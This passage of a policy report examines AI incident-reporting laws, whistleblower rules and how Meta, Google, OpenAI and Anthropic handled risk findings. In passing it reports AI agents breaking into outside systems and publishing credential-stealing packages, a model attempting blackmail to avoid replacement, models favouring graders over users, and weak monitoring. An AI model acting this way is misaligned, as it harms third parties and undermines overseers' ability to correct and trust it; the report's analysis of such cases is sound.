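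The European Commission has said that it also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, and so does a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed. Neither the Commission's statement nor the code is binding. The act may also not apply to a model that a developer uses only internally, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the EU's AI Office. LawAI thinks the vague definition may partly explain why, so the failure to report isn't good evidence of concealment. OpenAI did eventually report the German wiki incident, but the Commission would not say when.

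California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These deadlines make it harder for a company to keep a dangerous discovery to itself for years, as DuPont did with its water tests.

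But California's reporting thresholds are high. A developer that loses control of a model generally must report it only if someone dies or is hurt. If a model deceives its developer, the developer must report it only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach might not have qualified. Near misses mostly don't qualify, though reporting them did much to improve aviation safety.

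The public will learn little even from the incidents that are reported. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous annual totals, starting in 2027. This confidentiality may make companies more candid, but outside scientists can't learn much from a total. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered officials to recommend changes, including a definition that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

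### Employees and auditors

Developers decide which results to publish, so an employee may be the only person who can reveal that one has been left out. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

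This protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover a press officer who learns that a reassuring announcement contradicts an internal test. An older California law protects employees of all kinds, but only if they report a violation of a law. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, this leaves out people who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

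The ban on misleading statements narrows that gap. If the press officer's announcement concerned catastrophic risk, it may have violated SB 53, and reporting it to the government would then be protected. Telling a journalist or an outside scientist would be riskier. SB 53 also offers no reward like the one Dinesh Thakur received for exposing Ranbaxy.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect in January 2027 and, from 2028, will require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that neither California nor New York requires such audits, and that the maximum penalty under the Illinois act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A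 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill.

An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised or left a result out of its summary. But a company can comply fully with a framework that omits the most important question. Companies will also choose and pay their auditors, as Enron chose and paid Arthur Andersen, so they may prefer firms that are easily satisfied, which would be a form of industrial selection.

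### Thirty days before release

The US government has no general power to approve AI models before they go on sale. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Government scientists could then run tests that a developer had avoided, or repeat ones it had described too favourably.

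The arrangement is less voluntary than it sounds. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is, in practice, a licensing system.

Unlike drug approval, though, the order doesn't require a developer to produce evidence of safety, so a developer that has done little research can just hand over the model. The public also can't see what the government finds. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). With Vioxx, by contrast, the FDA posted the full count of heart attacks online.

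### Do lawsuits encourage testing or silence?

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for some of her claims. That August the parents of a teenager who had died in California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's software had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm.

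The second suit shows why a developer might hesitate to monitor users in distress, since each warning its software records could become evidence that the company knew. But a company that didn't monitor at all would look careless, and its ignorance would be little protection when the family already has the conversation on the victim's phone. Suits like this therefore probably encourage companies to test how their chatbots respond in a crisis. They do less to encourage research on gradual isolation, which is much harder to prove.

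On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If those warnings helped the plaintiffs win, other companies' lawyers would have good reason to tell executives to stop giving such warnings.

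The Federal Trade Commission's investigation creates a better incentive. The agency has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare what a company told customers with what its files show, as was done to expose the tobacco companies. A developer can reduce its legal risk by being honest, but also by making fewer promises or writing less down.

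What a developer knew can also matter under criminal hacking law. LawAI thinks the main federal hacking law arguably applies when a company's AI agents break into someone else's system, but courts would have to decide whether the company intended the break-in. LawAI wants Congress to extend the law to developers that act recklessly, which would give companies less reason to avoid finding out what their agents might do.

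Liability is least useful against the largest risks, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $1 trillion would lose no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models, so they would have less reason to fear their own research on misuse. But the public obtained the tobacco, asbestos and PFAS files through lawsuits, so the certifiers would need the power to demand similar documents.

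### Seven ways to fill the gaps

Ezell and Bucknall suggest seven kinds of reform to stop developers from distorting evidence about risk. The table compares them with current rules.

| Reform | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Require experiments | The EU requires developers to attack their models' safeguards | California lets developers choose their own tests |
| Move risk assessment outside the company | Illinois audits from 2028, and early federal access | Independent tests with published results |
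| Limit confidentiality | California developers must explain redactions | Detailed incident reports that outside scientists can read |
| Protect people who report risks | California protects safety staff, and others who report violations | Protection for other staff who report lawful dangers |
| Change liability or immunity | Ordinary lawsuits | A reason to study harms that victims can't prove |
| Expand legal privileges | Under the EU's code, reporting an incident doesn't admit wrongdoing | A rule like the one that keeps air crash reports out of court |
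| Improve scientific oversight | Developers must say how far outsiders took part in their assessments | Independent scientists with access to usage logs |

The new laws do the most to address control over who sees information, one of the four practices that Ezell and Bucknall describe. They partly address companies refusing to acknowledge a risk, since a developer that denies a catastrophic danger found in its own tests risks a penalty. They do little to stop a company from funding favourable scientists to make weak evidence look credible, because SB 53 imposes no duties concerning outside research grants.

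The largest gap is in what information companies generate. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what California learns about its internal models by assessing them less thoroughly. This gives developers the same incentive Wagner found among chemical makers. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report quarterly on each type of catastrophic risk and to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It would also let the state compel records and testimony.

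Even those changes would not cover harm that develops slowly in chatbot users. A panel like the one that studied PFOA's effects near DuPont's plant could investigate such harm, but it would need the developers' usage logs, with strong protection for users' privacy, and would have to follow those users for years.

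## How AI developers have handled their own findings on risk

Meta is the only AI developer whose research on gradual harm to its users has become public in bulk, because employees and lawsuits exposed it. That research concerns social media and virtual reality, not AI models, so it shows how Meta has treated unwelcome findings but not what the company knows about the risks of AI.

A company has obscured research to delay regulation only if it had evidence of harm and deliberately understated that evidence, at least partly to delay rules.

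### Meta's studies of its users

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of the company's internal pages to the Wall Street Journal and the US government. In a 2019 presentation, Facebook's researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Mark Zuckerberg told a House committee in March 2021 that the research he had seen suggested social apps could benefit mental health. That August two senators asked Facebook for its own findings on children, and the company replied with a letter that did not include the studies.

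Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues, that some of the studies had as few as 40 participants, and that none could establish cause. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, more of the girls who struggled with the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. These are good reasons not to treat the presentation as proof of harm, but they don't explain why senators could read it only after a leak. Meta said it kept such research confidential so that staff could speak frankly. Meta's conduct partly meets the definition, because it had the evidence and gave Congress a more favorable account, but its motive is debatable.

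In a court filing that became public in November 2025, school districts suing Meta said the company had run a study with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparing themselves with others. According to the filing, Meta then ended the project and told staff that media coverage of the company had tainted the result. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies, which had kept their findings to themselves. The school districts also allege that Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

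Meta says it stopped the study because the method let people's expectations affect the results, so that those who expected to feel better without Facebook did feel better. This flaw is real, but it affects every experiment of this kind, because people know when they have given up Facebook. Outside economists published one such experiment in 2020, which found that four weeks off Facebook slightly improved people's well-being. Readers could allow for the flaw in that study, and they could have done the same with Meta's.

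Meta has also allowed less flattering results to be published. It took part in a much larger experiment before the 2020 US election, and in 2025 the researchers reported that six weeks off Facebook improved users' emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. So Meta had no blanket policy of suppressing such studies. The halted study partly meets the definition. If a court confirms the filing's account of what Meta told Congress, the case for deliberate deception will be strong, but for now it rests on documents that the plaintiffs' lawyers selected.

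The claims about virtual reality depend more on testimony. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had restricted research on children who used its headsets. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had made sexual advances to his brother, who was under ten. According to Sattizahn, a manager had the recording and notes deleted. Meta answered that the critics had chosen examples to fit a false story, that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in this area since 2022, and that privacy law on children's data would explain any deletion.

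Privacy law is a reason to delete a child's words, but researchers can remove identifying details and keep the finding. The employees behind the complaint also said that lawyers began screening sensitive research after Haugen's leak, and suggested vaguer wording and the use of attorney–client privilege. If that is right, the leak informed the public but also led Meta to leave less evidence. This case also partly meets the definition.

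Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that it had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms for children and set penalties of $375 million, which the state's law allows only for willful violations. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said the apps had damaged her mental health, and awarded her about $6 million. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. The New Mexico verdict supports the claim that Meta misled people on purpose, but neither jury had to decide whether the company wanted to delay regulation.

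### Two papers at Google

The best-known dispute over research on AI itself began in 2020, when Google asked Timnit Gebru, the co-lead of its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper or take its employees' names off it. The paper described risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, including their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and their ability to produce fluent but misleading prose. Gebru sent a message setting conditions for staying at Google. The company treated it as a resignation, but she said she had been fired.

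Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper had arrived for review a day before its deadline and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The complaint had some substance, since Google researchers later calculated that one emissions estimate quoted in the paper was 88 times too high. But adding citations can usually fix such omissions. The paper came out in March 2021 anyway and drew far more readers than it would otherwise have had. Because it mostly reviewed research that was already public, Google had little hidden evidence to play down, and the episode does not show obfuscation.

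The same month Gebru left, Reuters reported that a senior manager had told researchers writing a paper on recommendation software, which chooses what people see next on a site, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this didn't mean hiding real challenges. A draft had warned that such software could promote disinformation and political polarization, whereas the published version said it could promote accurate information and fairness.

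The published paper was more positive than the original draft, and the instruction to change it was deliberate. This partly meets the definition of obscuring research to delay regulation, although nothing in the report connects the editing to a proposed rule. Google told staff in early 2021 that it would change how it reviewed sensitive papers.

### OpenAI's former employees

A company can also make evidence scarcer by keeping its employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred signers from mentioning that the agreements existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power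 to take those shares away.

Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's shares. One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Contracts like these could have hidden a great deal. Nobody has identified a finding about risk that they kept from the public, so obfuscation has not been shown, but outsiders were also less likely to hear of any while the contracts were in force.

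In December 2025, Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that his economic research team was turning into an advocacy arm of the company. Other sources told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the economic damage AI might do. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo to staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. A spokesperson said the team's analysis covered disruption as well as benefits.

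If OpenAI had finished studies of job losses and released only those with reassuring results, that would be selective sharing. The public account does not identify any finished study that OpenAI withheld, so it does not show that this happened. A list of the team's projects, with the reason for dropping each abandoned one, would do much to settle the question.

Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) gives a timeline of the most recent dispute. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. A week later, the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled anything. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling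 sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

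Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. The dismissals didn't conceal the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had disclosed it in July and METR had published a detailed report in late August. It is unknown what else the three may have told METR, so obfuscation has not been shown. The confidentiality policy and the messages in question would be the most useful evidence.

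Even a justified dismissal can discourage other people from speaking. The dismissed researchers wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to do things that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI". If employees are afraid to speak, an evaluator who depends on them to explain the company's records would learn less, whatever the company intended.

### What METR could and couldn't confirm at Anthropic

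Anthropic has given METR a good deal of internal evidence, which allows a rare comparison between a developer's public and private accounts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk that its models might act against the company's or users' intentions in high-stakes work. Anthropic rated this risk low, after previously rating it very low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would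 detect a higher risk if there were one.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Because of these examples, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public therefore had a more favorable picture of the monitoring than the evaluator did. But Anthropic gave METR the examples and let it publish the criticism, which makes it less likely that Anthropic was trying to hide the weakness. The second condition is partly met and the third is not shown.

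Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. The asbestos companies' contract with the Saranac Laboratory gave them a similar power. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed Anthropic's veto and reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions had changed. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't tell from it whether a company with such a veto has ever blocked another review.

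The terms have since improved. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information and soon used it heavily, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing material.

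The speed of this research affects risk because a developer whose models quickly improve their successors has less time to notice problems. In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version, said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, and then added that a speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

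A speed-up of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public sentence was true on that estimate. But it left out how close the estimate was to 2, and a reader might have pictured a much lower figure, such as 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. So the omission mattered, though Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high is an honest reason for the wording. Here too, the second condition is partly met, but the evidence does not show purpose.

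A letter Anthropic sent to Congress raises harder questions because Congress makes the rules. The letter concerned incidents in which Anthropic's models had got into other organizations' systems during security tests. It attributed them to a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic later backed away from that explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, which blamed poor operational security and two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

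Both explanations can be true, since the misconfiguration connected the models to the internet and their tendencies help explain what they did there. But according to the August post, Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model to report its tests of abilities and risks. The company therefore had evidence that the misconfiguration might not be the full explanation. Dario Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. The letter meets the second condition because it gave Congress a weaker picture than the company's later analysis did. The available evidence does not show whether its writers knew better or had reached a hasty conclusion.

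| Episode | Evidence of harm | Weaker picture | On purpose | To delay rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Instagram and teenagers | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Meta, halted Facebook study | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Not shown |
| Meta, children in virtual reality | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Not shown |
| Google, Gebru's paper | Met | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Google, "positive tone" | Partly met | Met | Met | Not shown |
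| OpenAI, exit agreements | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| OpenAI, economic research | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| OpenAI, dismissals | Met | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Anthropic, monitoring examples | Met | Partly met | Not shown | Not shown |
| Anthropic, research speed-up | Met | Partly met | Not shown | Not shown |
| Anthropic, letter to Congress | Met | Met | Not shown | Not shown |

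No episode meets all four conditions. Meta comes closest, but outsiders have also read its files more thoroughly than those of the other companies. For the others, "not shown" often means that outsiders haven't seen the documents that would settle the question, as was the case with DuPont and PFOA in 1970.

### Bad news that developers published

AI developers have also published many results that make their products look worse. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI released *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The paper tested whether reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader scores the results, teaches models to please the grader instead of the people they work for. The researchers took copies of OpenAI's model o3 from several points in a training run that included no safety training, and taught each copy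 that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later in the run did what the grader wanted more often.

This finding is awkward for OpenAI, which relies on such training. Outsiders had no access to the intermediate copies and couldn't easily have discovered it themselves, so OpenAI could have kept it quiet at little risk.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a staged test in which the model learned that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when it was told that its replacement shared its values. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide in their conversations. The figure doesn't show that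 ChatGPT made anyone worse, but only OpenAI had the logs to calculate it, and the company published it while a bereaved family was suing.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, after internal tests found large advances in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that the company may be underestimating its models' hidden abilities and how often they notice they are being tested. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights several lapses that Anthropic admitted, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed its models' written reasoning to grading, which can teach a model to write what the grader rewards.

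Publishing research on a product's risks is evidence against suppression, because a company trying to create doubt about those risks would have little reason to give its critics material. More damaging results are stronger evidence. Suppose an open developer would publish 90% of its mildly embarrassing results and a secretive one would publish 60%, while for results bad enough to delay a release the figures are 90% and 10%. A reader who starts with even odds, and assumes both kinds of developer get such results equally often, should be 60% confident that a developer is open after seeing it publish one mild result, or 90% confident if the result is serious instead.

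It also matters whether the news would have come out anyway. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests in which the company's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The UK's AI Security Institute had run the tests and published its own account eleven weeks earlier. Anthropic's analysis was useful, but the company could not have kept the incident secret.

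Anthropic's handling of one of the break-ins during its own security tests is better evidence of openness. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it reported in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. It notified everyone affected and published the result.

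The fourth incident also shows how a company can leave something out by accident. After July, a reader could not have told an honest report of three incidents from a dishonest one. METR had found a similar gap in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also noted minor misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

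Finding an omission requires a second list to compare with the published one. Mie and Rudén had one for pesticides because companies had filed studies in both America and Europe. For AI, an evaluator with inside access can compare the public report with the private one, as METR did. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where noted, the report found that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted.

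Outside evaluators face limits even when a company gives them inside access. For the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model through Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR worked unpaid, which removes one source of bias, but it still needed Anthropic's consent to test the model.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the more basic objection that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model that scores well on a test of its behaviour may only have learned to pass the test. Much of a developer's claim that risk is low therefore rests on its own judgment, which an auditor can't check like a bank balance. A company could publish all its results and still be wrong about the risk, or sound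 more certain than the results justify.

### Secrecy with a safety reason

Publishing a finding would sometimes be dangerous. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They didn't name the affected algorithms.

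This is risk research, because it shows what the companies' products could help an attacker do. The companies deliberately make the evidence scarcer by keeping the methods secret. But they told the public that the weaknesses exist, that the new "post-quantum" standards remain safe, and how to respond, so the secrecy doesn't obviously make the risk look smaller.

The companies' assurance that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" is harder to check. On December 2, three federal bodies had also found no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in a separate notice the same day. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).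 The two assessments are compatible if attackers would need a long time to exploit the weaknesses. But the companies' statement is misleading if the unpublished details show that an attacker could exploit them now.

A company using security as a pretext would withhold facts that are no use to an attacker, such as how many systems are affected. It would keep the full finding from officials who could act on it, or give them a softened version. It would also carry on as though the danger it cites weren't real. Anthropic and OpenAI are instead moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier plans. The move is expensive, which suggests they believe the danger is real.

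The case for secrecy is weakest for the discovery dates. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders can't confirm this without the dates. A date might reveal something about an unreleased model, or officials may have asked the companies to withhold it, but the statement includes no separate reason for leaving the dates out. An independent cryptographer with access to the full record could check both the dates and the claim that there is no immediate threat, without publishing anything an attacker could use.

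A time limit would help too. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give its maker a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes much longer, but a company with an honest reason for silence should be able to say what would end its silence, and the joint statement gives no such condition.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of its research speed are harder to judge, because safety and commercial interests both favor them. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Helping competitors go faster might well make AI more dangerous, and it would also cost Anthropic money. No outsider can tell from the redactions which reason mattered more. METR has the right to say what kind of evidence is missing and which conclusions depend on it, so readers at least won't mistake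 the published part for the whole.

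## What AI developers have said in public about risk and regulation

AI companies and their investors tell the public that regulation will hold back innovation, that governments should wait for better evidence of harm, and that AI could cause a catastrophe. A company can say any of these things sincerely or out of self-interest, and with or without misstating the evidence of harm.

### Counting influence in the news

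In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 ways AI companies influence regulation, from lobbying and political donations to breaking existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Most of the articles came from the months around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

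They found 249 instances. The largest categories were attempts to shape public debate and evasion of existing laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and labour. In 49 of the articles, they also found an argument justifying the influence. The most common were "regulation stifles innovation", in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape, in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and competitiveness.

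The results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private forum because they concerned this subject, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The coding also took a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their differences, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

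The count can't measure how much companies obscure research either. Most of the 27 mechanisms, such as an official leaving government for a job at an AI company, have nothing to do with research. A few are more relevant, such as "undermining risks/harms", but news articles seldom show what a company knew when it spoke. They also can't cover research that a company has successfully concealed. The same method, applied to newspapers in the 1970s, would have missed DuPont's unpublished studies of PFOA.

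The claim that regulation stifles innovation is usually a prediction about costs, which makes it ordinary lobbying.

### The campaign against SB 1047

Some opponents of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, did more than make predictions. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report incidents and take reasonable care to prevent disasters.

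The startup funder Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their software. An early version of the bill required developers to certify certain facts under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly lying, so a developer who failed to foresee misuse would not have committed perjury. Legislators removed the provision that August.

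Critics also said the bill would end open-weight releases, because it required developers to be able to shut a model down and they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Legislators limited that duty to copies under the developer's control. This worry was better founded than the one about jail, since a developer might still have faced a lawsuit over harm from a copy that someone else had modified.

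OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, replied that it applied to any company doing business in the state, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving away. That is a good answer, but even if OpenAI's forecast was wrong, it may not have been dishonest.

The jail claim misled people about a bill rather than about the harms of AI, so it falls outside the definition of obscuring research on risk, though it still misinformed any legislator who believed it. The closest thing to a claim about research came from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They were not a company, and their statement was a defensible description of the published evidence in 2024. A developer that said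 the same while holding contrary test results would have been obscuring them, but no such results have come to light.

### Money for elections

Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Mark Zuckerberg have put money into super PACs, political groups that can spend without limit on elections. Birhane and colleagues put the pledges at tens of millions of dollars, and they cite a New York Times headline that gives a combined $200 million for the new pro-AI groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

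Donations like these can win a company support in Congress without anyone discussing the evidence. They also help show what donors want. Brockman helped fund a campaign for "industry-friendly policies" in 2025, then in November 2026 signed a memo with Sam Altman that asked for shared limits on how capable AI may become. He may have changed his mind, but the two positions are also compatible if he opposes differing state laws and wants a national law. Voters could more easily tell what he wants if the groups he funds began to back candidates who support such limits.

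### Waiting for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that people who demand strong evidence before regulating AI are repeating a tactic that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay rules. They ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations that are hard to tell apart. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", one is from the physicist Fred Singer, who was arguing against climate action in 1990, and one is from the Lofgren letter.

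The similarity proves little about motives, because people who are honestly unconvinced use the same words. Casper and colleagues explain more persuasively why the evidence about AI is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they catch a chatbot's open insults more readily than its subtle prejudices. And a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

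The paper's most useful distinction is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they work, such as by requiring them to register models or report incidents. In food law, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they produce the missing evidence.

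An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some use of AI does 40 units of harm a year. A ban would prevent any harm but also lose 10 units of benefits a year, whether or not the use was harmful. People will find out whether it is harmful after five years, or after one year if developers have to report what they know, which costs 1 unit a year.

| Policy over five years | Average cost |
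|---|---|
| Ban the use at once | 50 |
| Wait | 40 |
| Require reports, then ban the use only if it is harmful | 21 |

Waiting is better than an immediate ban, as the people who ask for evidence say, but waiting while requiring reports is better than both. Its total of 21 consists of 8 for a year of possible harm, 5 for the reports, and 8 for the one-in-five chance of a four-year ban. If the reports revealed nothing, the total would be 45, which is worse than just waiting. The argument for process rules is therefore strongest for harms that show up in a developer's records, and weaker for dangers nobody yet knows how to measure.

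Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including outside risk assessments and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, though several US states have acted since.

### The case for patience

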